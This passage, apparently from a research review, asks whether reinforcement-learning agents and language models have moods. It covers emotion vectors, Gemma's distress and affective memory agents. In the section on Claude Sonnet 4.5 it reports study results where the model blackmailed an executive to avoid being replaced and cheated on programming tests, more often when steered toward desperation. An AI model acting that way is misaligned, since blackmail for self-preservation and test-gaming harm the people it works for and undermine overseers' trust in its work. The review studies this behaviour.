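Broekens's affect signal is easy to recognise as a mood, but it fails the fourth mark. The agent learns the same thing from ten figs whether it is doing well or badly, because affect changes only where it goes next. The momentum model emphasises learning instead, since its mood changes how large a reward the figs seem to be. An engineer could meet all five marks with one signal that changes both where the agent goes and how large its rewards seem.

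Lee and colleagues' uncertainty signal has every mark of a mood, at least in part, but it has no valence. E would be high both for a forager that finds far more fruit than expected everywhere and for one that finds far less. Their state is more like being unsettled than being cheerful or gloomy. Tiwari's stress signal has a valence, but only a negative one.

Some signals look like moods but don't work like them, because they have no effect on the agent. *Grounding Insight* (2026) describes a running average of the size of prediction errors, good or bad, meant to show people what an agent is learning. The average peaks during early exploration and fades as performance levels off. Like a mood, it outlasts each surprise, but it does not change how the agent learns or chooses.

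### Is a thermostat in a mood?

An entropy controller works like a thermostat. It measures one quantity, compares it with a target, and acts to close the gap. It seems odd to call the weight it sets on the entropy bonus a mood, because a mood drifts back to normal even if nothing has corrected the conditions that caused it. The weight stays at whatever level keeps entropy on target, just as a thermostat may run the heating for months in a cold winter to keep a room at 20°C.

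The usual thermostat also responds only to the quantity it controls. Low entropy raises the weight, which raises entropy. A mood has broader effects, so an animal that finds poor figs also treats plums differently. That breadth depends on connecting the signal to outcomes in general, as Broekens and Tiwari did, not on the form of the equation.

Tiwari's agent works like a thermostat that regulates stress, since a higher α should remove the errors that cause the stress. This doesn't rule out counting stress as a mood. Some psychologists hold that people also act to repair their bad moods, as Taquet and colleagues argued from the way people choose activities. A mood can therefore be part of a feedback loop, although being part of one is not enough to make something a mood.

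### One variable for several settings

Most of these controllers tune one setting at a time, whereas the theories of mood suggest that one state changes several. Controlling several settings with one variable would make the search easier. If the forager tried five values each of α, β and γ, it would have 125 combinations to compare, but a single variable with five levels would give it only five. The settings would also change together when they should. After a sudden change in the environment, for example, the forager should raise α to learn faster and lower β to explore more. It may also need a lower γ because, as Schweighofer and Doya point out, long-range predictions are unreliable in a changing environment.

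The drawback is that some situations call for changing α without changing β. Suppose E and A are both 1, so that Lee and colleagues' formulas give an α of 0.5 and a β of 1. If harvests become much more variable while their average stays the same, A might rise to 9. The forager should then cut its α to 0.1 and leave β alone. An agent with a single variable that always raised α and lowered β together could not do this.

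Agent57 sets both curiosity and horizon with one choice, since its list pairs more curiosity with a shorter horizon. The survey by Moerland and colleagues describes other examples, including a 2015 robot-navigation system in which Williams and colleagues trained two signals to adjust several parameters at once and named them only afterwards. They called one signal "happy" because it rose with progress and control, fell with pain and uncertainty, and made the robot go faster. They called the other "fear" because it rose with pain and novelty and had the opposite effects.

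Researchers who decided by hand which learning settings an emotion controls made different choices. Moerland and colleagues describe one system in which fear adjusts the learning rate and another in which it adjusts the discount factor. *Normative Feeling* (2024) uses evolution instead. One hundred simulated agents share a resource, and each has a mood that fades every turn. Selection shapes how events such as going hungry affect the mood and how the mood affects behaviour.

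None of these studies compares a shared variable with separate controllers for each setting, in the same agent and on the same tasks, which is the comparison needed to show that sharing helps. Lee and colleagues compared theirs only with standard methods, and one of their side simulations shows how linked settings can work against each other. They made an agent choose more randomly around the moments when two options swapped payoffs, expecting the extra exploration to help. The agent picked the option it valued more only 52% of the time, compared with 76% without the change, but it did not reliably learn the swap any faster. The extra exploration had reduced its uncertainty, which lowered its α. When they held α constant, the added randomness did speed up learning.

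In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), agents develop behaviour resembling a psychological disorder when researchers alter a single term in the reward or the discount factor. When researchers alter two terms together, the result differs from the sum of the separate effects. An engineer therefore cannot predict what a shared variable will do by testing its effect on each setting separately.

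In a 2017 survey, Moerland and colleagues found many reports that agents with emotions learned faster or earned more reward than agents without them. But almost every team had designed its own task, and no team had repeated another's. The later tests of mood-like signals described here have the same weakness. Broekens used small mazes, Lee and colleagues used a bandit of their own design, and Tiwari used a handicapped opponent. The controllers with the strongest evidence behind them, such as Agent57's bandit and the entropy controllers, were not built to resemble moods.

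## Does a language model have a mood during a conversation?

Most of the controllers in the last section adjust an agent while it learns. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed during a conversation, so any mood it has must lie in the conversation's text or in what the model computes from that text. Researchers have found states in those computations that correspond to emotions and change what models do. But whenever such a state has seemed to last, the text that caused it was still in the model's input.

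### What can carry over from one reply to the next

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token in its context, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. A mechanism called attention lets the computation for a new token draw on earlier tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. The software usually caches the results that attention needs from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

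The cache is an internal state that lasts through the conversation, but the model could recompute all of it from the same text. Later messages also don't change what is already stored. If a user is rude at the start and apologises ten messages later, the activations for the rude message stay the same, and only tokens after the apology can reflect both. By contrast, the recurrent agents in the last section overwrite one state at every step and need no record of what led to it.

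*Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that chat services create an appearance of continuity by sending the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message or by keeping a separate memory. A mood that lasted beyond the conversation would need something outside the model, such as the stored affect variable in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026).

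### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of how emotions appear inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write about 1,200 short stories about characters who felt it, and told the model never to name the emotion. They then averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result was an emotion vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to that emotion concept.

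Suppose a model had only two activations per token. If the fear stories average (3, 1) and all the stories average (1, 2), the fear vector is (2, −1). A token with activations (4, 1) then scores

4 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 7

on fear, and a token with activations (1, 4) scores −2. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a small multiple of the vector to its activations as it works.

The main axis along which the 171 vectors differed correlated with human ratings of valence (r = 0.81), and another correlated with ratings of arousal (r = 0.66). The vectors also respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a life-threatening 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

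Steering showed that the vectors affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens that described an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average. An activity that used to win half of its comparisons with some rival would then win

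1 / (1 + 10^(−212/400)) = 77%

of them. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the rating by 303 points, which would reduce the same activity's share to 15%.

Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. This test used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time when it was strongly increased.

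Valence alone does not explain these effects, because adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common. The emotion lasted in the steered runs only because the experimenters kept adding the vector, much as a constant supply of a drug could hold an animal's settings in place.

### The search for a lasting state

Without steering, the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and Sofroniew and colleagues call them "locally scoped". In one conversation, the "calm" vector was inactive on a frantic user's message and active on the model's calm reply. Across eight prompts that called for a reply in a different tone from the user's, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with their activity just before the reply (r = 0.11). Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotion well (r = 0.87).

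The model also uses the same emotion vectors for itself, the user and characters in a story. One set represents the emotions of whoever is speaking, and another represents those of the other speaker.

Someone in a bad mood stays in it even while talking about something unrelated, such as train times, so the researchers looked for a signal in the model that persists in the same way. They generated dialogues in which a preamble gave a character one of 15 emotions, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations while the character spoke. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

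| What the character does | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

These figures, even the 39% for neutral topics, are not strong evidence for a lasting state, because they come from held-out examples of the same artificial dialogues. When Sofroniew and colleagues ran the classifier on a large collection of natural documents, its signal was very weak, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

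They suggest that a lasting state might still exist, either represented in a way that a simple classifier of this kind cannot detect or implicit in the cache, where attention can recall it when needed.

In another experiment, they wrote passages in which two people felt different emotions, then mentioned each person again. At each new mention, that person's emotion became active in the model's later layers, while the other person's stayed low. The model had recalled the emotion, and had not kept both active in the meantime.

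### Is recall a kind of persistence?

The fruit forager can show how little difference there may be between recalling a mood and keeping one. Suppose it finds 6 more figs than it expected, and then visits two other trees that yield exactly what it expected. If its mood is a running average of surprises with α = 0.2, the mood rises to 1.2 and then fades to 0.96 and 0.77. A second forager has no running average but writes every surprise in a diary. When it needs a mood, it reads the diary and calculates

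0.2 × 0.8² × 6 = 0.77

The two foragers would behave identically. If a mood is whatever plays this role in behaviour, the diarist has one, and a language model that recalls earlier events through attention might too. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly think our intuition that an emotional state must persist may not suit language models, because these models can look back at any earlier token, whereas brains keep states going through continuing activity and chemicals. The model's cache is also more than a transcript, because it stores internal states from the time of the event.

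But if someone tears the page about the figs out of the diary, the second forager's mood drops to 0, while the first forager's stays at 0.77. People can also remain gloomy after forgetting what upset them. By the working list in the first section, a state that vanishes without its input is only a reaction. One could answer that the cause was the event, such as a rude message arriving, and that the transcript is the model's memory of it. Whether recall counts as persistence then depends on whether we treat the context as part of the system or as its input.

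The stronger objection is that a language model's recall is selective. The diarist calculates the same average before every decision, but the model recalls what training has made useful for predicting the next words. Sofroniew and colleagues note that a person who has received devastating news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. A model that recalls sadness only when the conversation returns to the bad news has a memory of a sad event. To have something like a mood, it would also have to recall the sadness while answering a question about train times, and the sadness would have to affect the answer.

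There is some evidence that the model recalls earlier emotional context while processing unrelated text. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it two prompts that were identical except that a couple's marriage had been going "really good" in one and "really hard" in the other. Both then described the couple's anniversary party. In the later layers, activation of the "happy" vector differed slightly between the prompts throughout the party description and by much more just before the reply. This is a weak test, though, because the party was relevant to the marriage.

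Recalling a user's emotion also differs from adopting it. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, gives 1.89 times as much attention to emotional words in the user's message as to the other words while writing a reply. Yet in 77% of examples the reply matched the user's emotion less closely than the message did, and the shift was largest for anger and fury.

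### Tone that lasts through a conversation

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, found that the initial emotional tone of a text remained detectable in a language model's activations for hundreds of tokens. They collected about 400,000 Reddit-style comments, each labelled with one of six emotions or as neutral, and trained classifiers to identify the emotion from the activations of several open models. The best classifier was right 81% of the time.

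The emotional words were still in the context, so the activations for every later token could draw on them directly. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model carries the tone forward or looks it up again at each step. A classifier can also detect information that the model never uses.

Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tracked a small Llama model's states over 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday matters such as meal planning and sleep. After each turn, Martorell asked the model to rate states such as how happy it was from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with its activations from before the question. The model could see the conversation so far but not its earlier ratings.

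When the model simply gave its most likely answer, it repeated the same few numbers. Martorell therefore averaged over all ten digits, weighting each by its probability. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.3, 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.1, its rating is

0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.8

These finer ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the internal measurements of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Steering the activations shifted the ratings in the expected direction, so the ratings depended on the internal state and were not just polite answers given out of habit.

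This shows that the states change during ordinary conversations and that the model's reports track them to some extent. It does not show that a state from turn 3 still affects turn 8 after the topic has changed. The model had the whole conversation in context at every rating, and the internal measurement came from the latest reply, so a series of separate reactions would produce the same correlations.

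Some drift in tone may depend more on the model than on events in the conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that from early to late in conversations, the score for a neutral tone fell from 0.61 to 0.41 in Qwen 3.5 and rose from 0.71 to 0.86 in Nemotron. If this drift is a mood returning to a baseline, the two models would need quite different baselines, and Qwen's would be more emotional than its early tone.

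### Gemma's distress

Google's Gemma models come to express distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable number puzzles and answered every attempt with a message such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model scored the frustration in each response from 0 to 10, with low scores for responses that merely apologised and the highest for incoherent pleading in capital letters.

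The largest Gemma 3 model's average distress score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns, and more than 70% of its runs reached 5 or above. Google's Gemini models also expressed elevated distress. For every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1% of runs reached 5.

The steady rise looks like a mood that worsens through a run of bad outcomes, but it could also come from the model continuing in the style of the text before it, as language models tend to do. Every rejection was still in the context, along with the model's own unhappy replies. Those replies could lead to more unhappy replies, in a loop like the one in the momentum model.

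Soligo and colleagues took extremely distressed responses, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest and had several models continue from there. No model consistently recovered. Even a version of Gemma retrained to stay calm, which hardly ever became distressed in their main tests, scored 5 or above in 38% of its continuations. Distress could therefore carry over from the text to a model that rarely produced any itself.

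The researchers briefly retrained the model by pairing 280 frustrated responses with calm responses to the same puzzles and training it to prefer the calm ones. Across all their tests, the share of responses scoring 5 or above fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the model did no worse on standard tests of mathematics and reasoning. Training it on calm responses alone had failed.

They also checked whether retraining had only taught the model to hide its distress. Changing just the last layers, closest to the output, did little, while changing a few middle layers worked almost as well as changing all of them. Measurements inside the model showed less negative emotion, even when it was reading very frustrated text.

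Retraining changes the weights, so it is more like a change of temperament than an improvement in mood. Before their developers trained them to be assistants, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress. That training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. So the weights explain why Gemma expresses distress more easily than Qwen, and the context explains when it does. Neither the weights nor the context provides the kind of persistence that the forager gets from its running average.

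Soligo and colleagues also mention Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report that accompanies the model. It describes signs of distress, in both the text and the activations, in specific cases where the model's reasoning was in conflict. Distress tied to a particular conflict resembles an emotion more than a mood.

### Do emotional prompts change any settings?

In the first family of theories, a mood would change how a model explores or learns, not just its tone. The most obvious such setting in a language model is the sampling temperature, 1/β, but whoever runs the model chooses it, and nothing in the conversation can change it.

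Emotional text can still have the same effect by changing the model's scores for its options. If angry text in the context halves the gap between two options' scores from 1.2 to 0.6, a model with β at 1 picks the higher-scoring one 65% of the time instead of 77%, just as it would if β were halved. Similarly, a model with fixed weights can revise its choices quickly or slowly after a loss, as if it had a high or low α.

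In 2023, Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues provided early evidence by using prompts to induce anxiety in language models. Martorell describes the effects on behaviour as growing with the dose. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one effect was more exploration in a two-option bandit task. Anxious people also explore more, and in both cases the extra exploration need not mean a lower β.

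Ho and colleagues ran a longer test with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which the player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a draw but have penalties so large that the player loses money in the long run. The other two pay $50 a draw and leave the player ahead. They had each model write a scene that would evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming the emotion, and kept the scene in the context throughout the game. They used four open models in three kinds of agent, with 18 runs for each combination.

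In a 2008 experiment with people, happy players improved sharply early in the game and sad players more gradually. The models showed no significant difference on average between emotional and neutral conditions. Anger had an effect in some combinations of model and agent, but the direction varied. With the simplest agent, which receives only a list of past results, Qwen models in the anger condition tried fewer decks in the first ten draws (a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations), while GPT-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B tended to try more.

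One of the Qwen models also settled on a single deck about 11 draws earlier when angry. This effect had a p-value of 0.0003 and would remain significant after correcting for the twelve combinations of model and agent tested. Settling earlier did not lead to reliably better or worse choices later in the game. In one model, anger also weakened the response to a poor start, so the model kept choosing bad decks for longer.

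The direction of the effects depended on the model and on the agent built around it, which suggests that emotional text does not change one global setting in the same way in every model. All four models were small, with about 20 billion parameters or fewer, so the strongest current models may respond differently. The emotional scene also stayed in the context throughout each game, and Ho and colleagues suggest removing or weakening it partway through in future experiments.

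### Fixed processing or reorganised processing?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues fall short of emotions because emotions both interpret a situation and then reorganise how the whole system processes information. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for the whole episode.

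Goldenberg and Gross think Claude partly does the first of these. But the network performs the same sequence of calculations for every token, whichever emotion vector is active, and the vectors influence the output like any other feature of the context, such as the language of the conversation. Goldenberg and Gross also point out that human emotions lack consistent signatures in the brain, so a vector that represents fear the same way every time looks to them like a learned concept of fear. They do not require a body or conscious feelings for emotion, and they would accept evidence of lasting changes in attention, processing speed and responses.

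Their argument about fixed processing is weaker than it seems. A brain's wiring also stays much the same during an episode of fear, while the flow of activity through it changes. In a language model, the activations determine which earlier tokens receive attention, so an active emotion vector could in principle narrow attention without any change to the weights. A model can also decide faster or slower, even though it does a fixed amount of work per token, by writing less or more reasoning before it answers.

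Some results point towards reorganisation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) proposes that an emotion vector does more than imitate if activating it changes the system's strategy, for instance by shifting exploration to exploitation or making shortcuts more salient. Steering towards "desperate" made the model take shortcuts. In one programming task, it cheated in every run instead of 30% of them. The text showed no clear sign of desperation, so the change is hard to dismiss as emotional language.

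Goldenberg and Gross could reply that an experimenter imposed this change. Without intervention, the "desperate" vector rises as tests fail and drops once the cheating solution passes them. This roughly matches the time course of an emotion but fits a mood less well, since a mood should linger into the next task.

### An estimate of how the task is going

The second family of theories, in which mood tracks how well things are going, has a closer match inside language models. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. Shifting the activations along this direction changed the model's confidence in several subject areas.

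*Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review by Williams (2026), describes a similar finding by Han and colleagues, who trained a small Qwen model to navigate mazes in which one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. The direction in the model's activations that separated good outcomes from bad ones also tracked success on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics problems. Steering the activations towards the bad end made the model less confident, more likely to refuse requests and prone to loops of self-correction. Steering had the same effect on models that had not been trained on the mazes, so the direction seems to have existed before the training.

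One internal quantity in language models rises with success and falls with failure on very different tasks. It also affects confidence and persistence, so it resembles a mood in several ways. But *The Value Axis* compares it to the value function in reinforcement learning, which corresponds to the forager's expectation v. Mood in the momentum model depends on surprises, so a language model that expected to fail and did would have a low v and a neutral mood. Williams adds that knowing how well one is doing differs from feeling good or bad about it. A calm chess player can know she is losing without being very upset.

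Nobody has shown that this estimate carries over between tasks. If a model fails at a piece of code and the user then asks about a holiday, the estimate may stay low or reset with the new question. If it stayed low, it would be much more like a mood, even if the model obtained it by recalling the failure from the context.

Williams lists four effects of moods and emotions on thought in people and animals. Unpleasant states draw attention to threats, bring back bad memories, make ambiguous signs look worse and increase sensitivity to losses. None of the three main studies that Williams reviews, including those of Sofroniew and Han, tested any of these effects. The closest result is from Ho and colleagues, who found that anger made some agents less sensitive to penalties. Unpleasant states usually have the opposite effect, although the result would fit the finding that angry people judge risks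 optimistically.

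## Can an agent with memory carry a mood from one session to the next?

When a conversation ends, its text leaves the model's context, and any mood that depended on that text goes too. An agent built around the model can still carry something into the next session. It can save notes and reread them, or store an explicit affect variable outside the model, such as a number for how good or bad its state is. Its developers can also change the model's weights. Researchers have built agents that use notes and affect variables, and these stored states outlast the messages that produced them, but so far they have mostly changed the agents' tone.

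### Notes that the agent reads again

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an ordinary agent keeps between sessions: user profiles, a searchable store of past conversations, and a history of finished tasks and their outcomes. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* cites evidence that leading models fail to hold a hidden state from turn to turn even when told to.

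Such a store can hold emotional events, but the agent usually searches it by topic. Suppose the fruit forager keeps a diary and, before visiting a tree, looks up the pages about that kind of tree. A terrible week with the figs will then change how it treats figs but not plums. Similarly, if a user was abusive on Monday while asking about train times, the agent will find its note about the abuse when someone asks about trains on Tuesday, but not when someone asks for a recipe. The agent remembers an emotional event, but a mood would also affect how it responds to the recipe request.

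Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that an external log is not by itself autobiographical memory. The test is whether a retrieved event lastingly changes the agent's evaluations, choices and expectations, or only adds words to the prompt. Zare also asks whether the agent can tell events it caused from events it only read about.

### Searching memories by emotional weight

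An agent could also search its notes by emotional importance. *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) stores each significant event twice, once as a fact and once as an emotional memory with a salience between 0 and 1. The agent picks the 30 emotional memories most similar to the present situation, then keeps the 10 with the highest salience. In one scenario, a teacher called Sara finds a late electricity notice. Her memory of a childhood winter without power has a salience of 0.98, so the agent can keep it over memories that match the situation more closely.

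The researchers had marked 10 of the 36 emotional memories in each of three scenarios as critical. The full system retrieved 9.3 of them on average, compared with 5.0 when the agent ranked the same memories by similarity alone. But this test was easy to pass. In Sara's scenario, the ten critical memories are also the ten with the highest salience, and the first stage rejects only 6 of the 36. If it picked its 30 at random, it would still pass on

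10 × 30/36 = 8.3

critical memories on average, and the second stage would keep them all. Five people also rated the agents' replies without knowing which system had written them, and found no significant difference.

Ranking by salience also differs from the way moods affect memory. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes mood-congruent memory, people's tendency to recall events that match their current mood, but Sara's childhood memory has the same salience whether she is cheerful or sad.

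PsychoAgent keeps a separate record of each character's current state, on scales from 0 to 10, and puts it in the prompt. At each step, the language model proposes a change and the program applies a tenth of it. In a simulated three-day family story, the stress of one character, Sara, rose from 3.0 to about 8.1. Amanlou and colleagues accept that a single story cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of the plot. They also warn that an agent might keep retrieving the same intense memories, much as people ruminate, and suggest limiting how often it can do so.

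### An affect variable with inertia

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, a January 2026 study by Sukesh Subaharan, stored an agent's emotional state outside the model as three numbers: valence, arousal and dominance. The agent held a scripted 25-turn conversation about philosophy in which the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. After each turn, a program scored the emotional tone of the exchange, updated the numbers and wrote them into the prompt for the next reply.

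The update gives the state inertia, set by a momentum coefficient μ between 0 and 1:

new velocity = μ × velocity + (1 − μ) × (signal − state)

new state = state + new velocity

Momentum here is a property of the state itself, whereas in Eldar and colleagues' theory it is a trend in rewards. Suppose the signal is −0.4 on every hostile turn and +0.4 on every friendly one. This invented example ignores how the state affects later replies.

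| Turn | Signal | State at μ = 0 | State at μ = 0.8 | State at μ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (first hostile turn) | −0.4 | −0.40 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| 11 | −0.4 | −0.40 | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| 14 (first friendly turn) | +0.4 | +0.40 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.4 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| 20 | +0.4 | +0.40 | +0.82 | +0.14 |

At μ = 0.8, the state becomes more negative than anything in the conversation, and later more positive. At μ = 0.95, it stays negative through six friendly turns.

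Subaharan ran each version five times. A run counted as recovered if valence rose above zero after its lowest point. Path dependence is the area between the falling and rising parts of the valence curve.

| Version | Runs that recovered | Path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| No stored state | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| μ = 0 | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

With moderate inertia, the agent's state lagged behind the conversation but still recovered, while strong inertia kept it negative to the end. The equations largely guarantee this result, because the study measured the variable they control. Subaharan checked informally that different settings changed the tone of the replies, but did not test whether the settings changed any decisions.

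The version with μ = 0 has no memory of its own. Its rule is

new state = state + α × (signal − state)

and Subaharan set α to 1, which makes the new state a copy of the latest signal. It differs from the version with no stored state only in that the model reads its latest score before replying, so this feedback must explain its recoveries. The version with no stored state also had little to recover from, since its valence stayed near zero throughout. An α of 0.2 would have tested ordinary persistence without inertia.

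The signal was crude. It came from VADER, a program that scores text largely by looking up positive and negative words in a list. VADER scored the user's words as well as the model's, so the agent's state partly reflected the user's tone. Subaharan used one script and one model with 7 billion parameters, and a larger model might respond differently to the same numbers. The study also didn't carry the state from one conversation to the next, although saving its three numbers would be easy.

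### Sentipolis

*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave lasting emotional states to 25 characters in a simulated town. Each state consists of pleasure, arousal and dominance, on scales from −1 to 1. It gets a fast update after every exchange in a conversation and a slow update when the character reflects, which happens once enough important events have built up. For the slow update, the model uses the character's memories, personality and current state to decide how the state should change.

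In one conversation, a grocer called Tom and a pharmacist called John gossip about a man who may run for mayor. Tom's pleasure rises from 0.22 to 0.72, while John's falls from 0.22 to −0.07. To put such numbers into words, the program finds the nearest examples among 264,705 speech recordings that people labelled for emotion. The model then writes a short description of the character's feelings, which goes into later prompts. The program also stores each new memory with its emotional impact.

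Every state fades towards zero with a half-life of two hours. Eight hours after the conversation, without further events, Tom's pleasure would be

0.72 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.045

The numbers can therefore carry a mood between conversations on the same day, but hardly overnight. Only the memories could carry it further, and Fu and colleagues simulated just 12 hours, which is too short to show whether they do.

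They compared these characters with similar ones that had no emotional state, and three language models scored the results out of 10. The table gives the scores from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Emotional continuity means a character's feelings stay coherent over time.

| Model playing the characters | Continuity without emotional state | Continuity with it | Believability without it | Believability with it |
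|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model, became more consistent but less believable according to all three judges. Fu and colleagues suggest that smaller models respond to a description of an emotion by overacting. With Grok, empathy fell by about 6% on average, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to the characters' own feelings.

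They also tested the system with parts removed, using one model and one judge. Cutting the link from emotion to memory and dialogue lowered continuity by 1.72 points, and stopping feelings from fading lowered believability by 1.22 points. But both changes raised the scores for emotional appropriateness. Linguists who rated a sample of the conversations largely agreed with the model judge. All these scores measure how the characters come across in conversation, where describing their feelings in the prompt should have the most obvious effect.

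### Whose feelings does the memory hold?

Many systems with "affective memory" store the user's feelings. Lu and Li (2025), in *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents*, describe an agent that tracks how a user feels about particular things, such as the taste of a coffee. Each new remark updates the record:

new score = (W × old score + S × remark's score) / (W + S)

where W is the weight of the earlier evidence and S is the strength of the remark. If the positive score is 0.8 with a weight of 4, a lukewarm remark with a score of 0.3 and a strength of 1 lowers it to 0.7. This is the learning rule from the first section with α = S/(W + S), or 0.2 here, and α shrinks as evidence accumulates. The score is like the forager's value for the fig tree. It concerns one thing, and it would not make the agent gloomy about anything else.

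*ENPMR-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can find memories that suit a user's emotional needs, such as a memory about other people for a user who feels cut off. In *MemEmo*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested five memory systems on extracting emotional information, updating it and answering questions about it, and none scored above 45% overall.

An agent that chose its memories by mood would probably often retrieve one with the right emotion but the wrong event, and the matching emotion can hide the mistake. In *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored 8,030 short experiences and asked about 1,103 of them. Searching by emotion alone returned a memory with the right emotion for 29% of the questions but the right event for only 4%. Searching by facts found the right event for 72%.

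An agent can record that a user has been grieving for months while its own state, if it has one, stays neutral. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a system that combines the user's goals, boundaries, vulnerability and stress into one signal, which changes how the model generates and selects its replies. The signal works somewhat like a global setting, but it depends on how the user is doing, not on how the agent is doing.

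### Tone, choices and learning

A stored mood can be vivid in an agent's text but have little influence on what the agent does. In *Feeling First, Speaking Second*, Buscaroli and Tamburini (2026) store an agent's mood as a sentence that a language model rewrites at every turn. The agent then plans what to do, writes a private monologue of unfiltered feeling, and combines the two into a spoken reply.

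In one scenario, an agent plays Mario, a worker whom a police officer questions about a crime he did not commit. Mario's monologue was full of panic, and two language models acting as judges rated such monologues 4.78 out of 5 for plausibility. But his replies were too calm for an innocent man under arrest. The agent had planned to cooperate before it wrote the monologue, and its replies followed the plan. The score for combining feeling and plan was 3.50 in this scenario, compared with 4.20 in a therapy session. Buscaroli and Tamburini propose writing the monologue first so that it can constrain the plan. These scores come from only four conversations with one small model, so the problem may not be general.

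Zare's argument about embodiment suggests why a mood written into a prompt can fail to affect an agent's behavior. A model can ignore a statement that a battery is low, or later text can contradict it, but a robot with an empty battery stops. A mood in a prompt is also only text, so it competes with instructions and goals. Neuromodulators act directly on the brain's circuits, and a program could do something similar by using the stored mood to set the sampling temperature.

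In some agents, the stored state does affect actions. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes simulated characters whose program blends each new emotion with the previous one in a fixed 70/30 ratio. The blended emotion influences which action a character takes, and the actions change its health and stamina, which affect how strong its emotions are. The stored emotion therefore affects more than tone, but it does not change how the character learns.

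None of these systems has been shown to change how fast an agent learns or how much it explores. The momentum model suggests a simple way to add an effect on learning. Suppose an agent with a stored mood of 2 and a mood bias f of 1 adds the bonus from its mood to each outcome it records. It would then record a harvest of 10 from a tree as 12. In later sessions, it would read the inflated figure and prefer that tree, even after its mood had returned to 0.

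Notes could also preserve an emotion's effect by accident. In the card game that Ho and colleagues used, one kind of agent wrote itself short notes on strategy. When this agent ran on GPT-oss-20b, it tended to turn early results into firm rules and follow them. If anger affected those rules, they would still guide the agent's choices after the angry text was removed from its context. The emotion would then have left a lasting belief rather than a lasting mood. The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because the angry text stayed in the context throughout.

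### Deleting or copying the state

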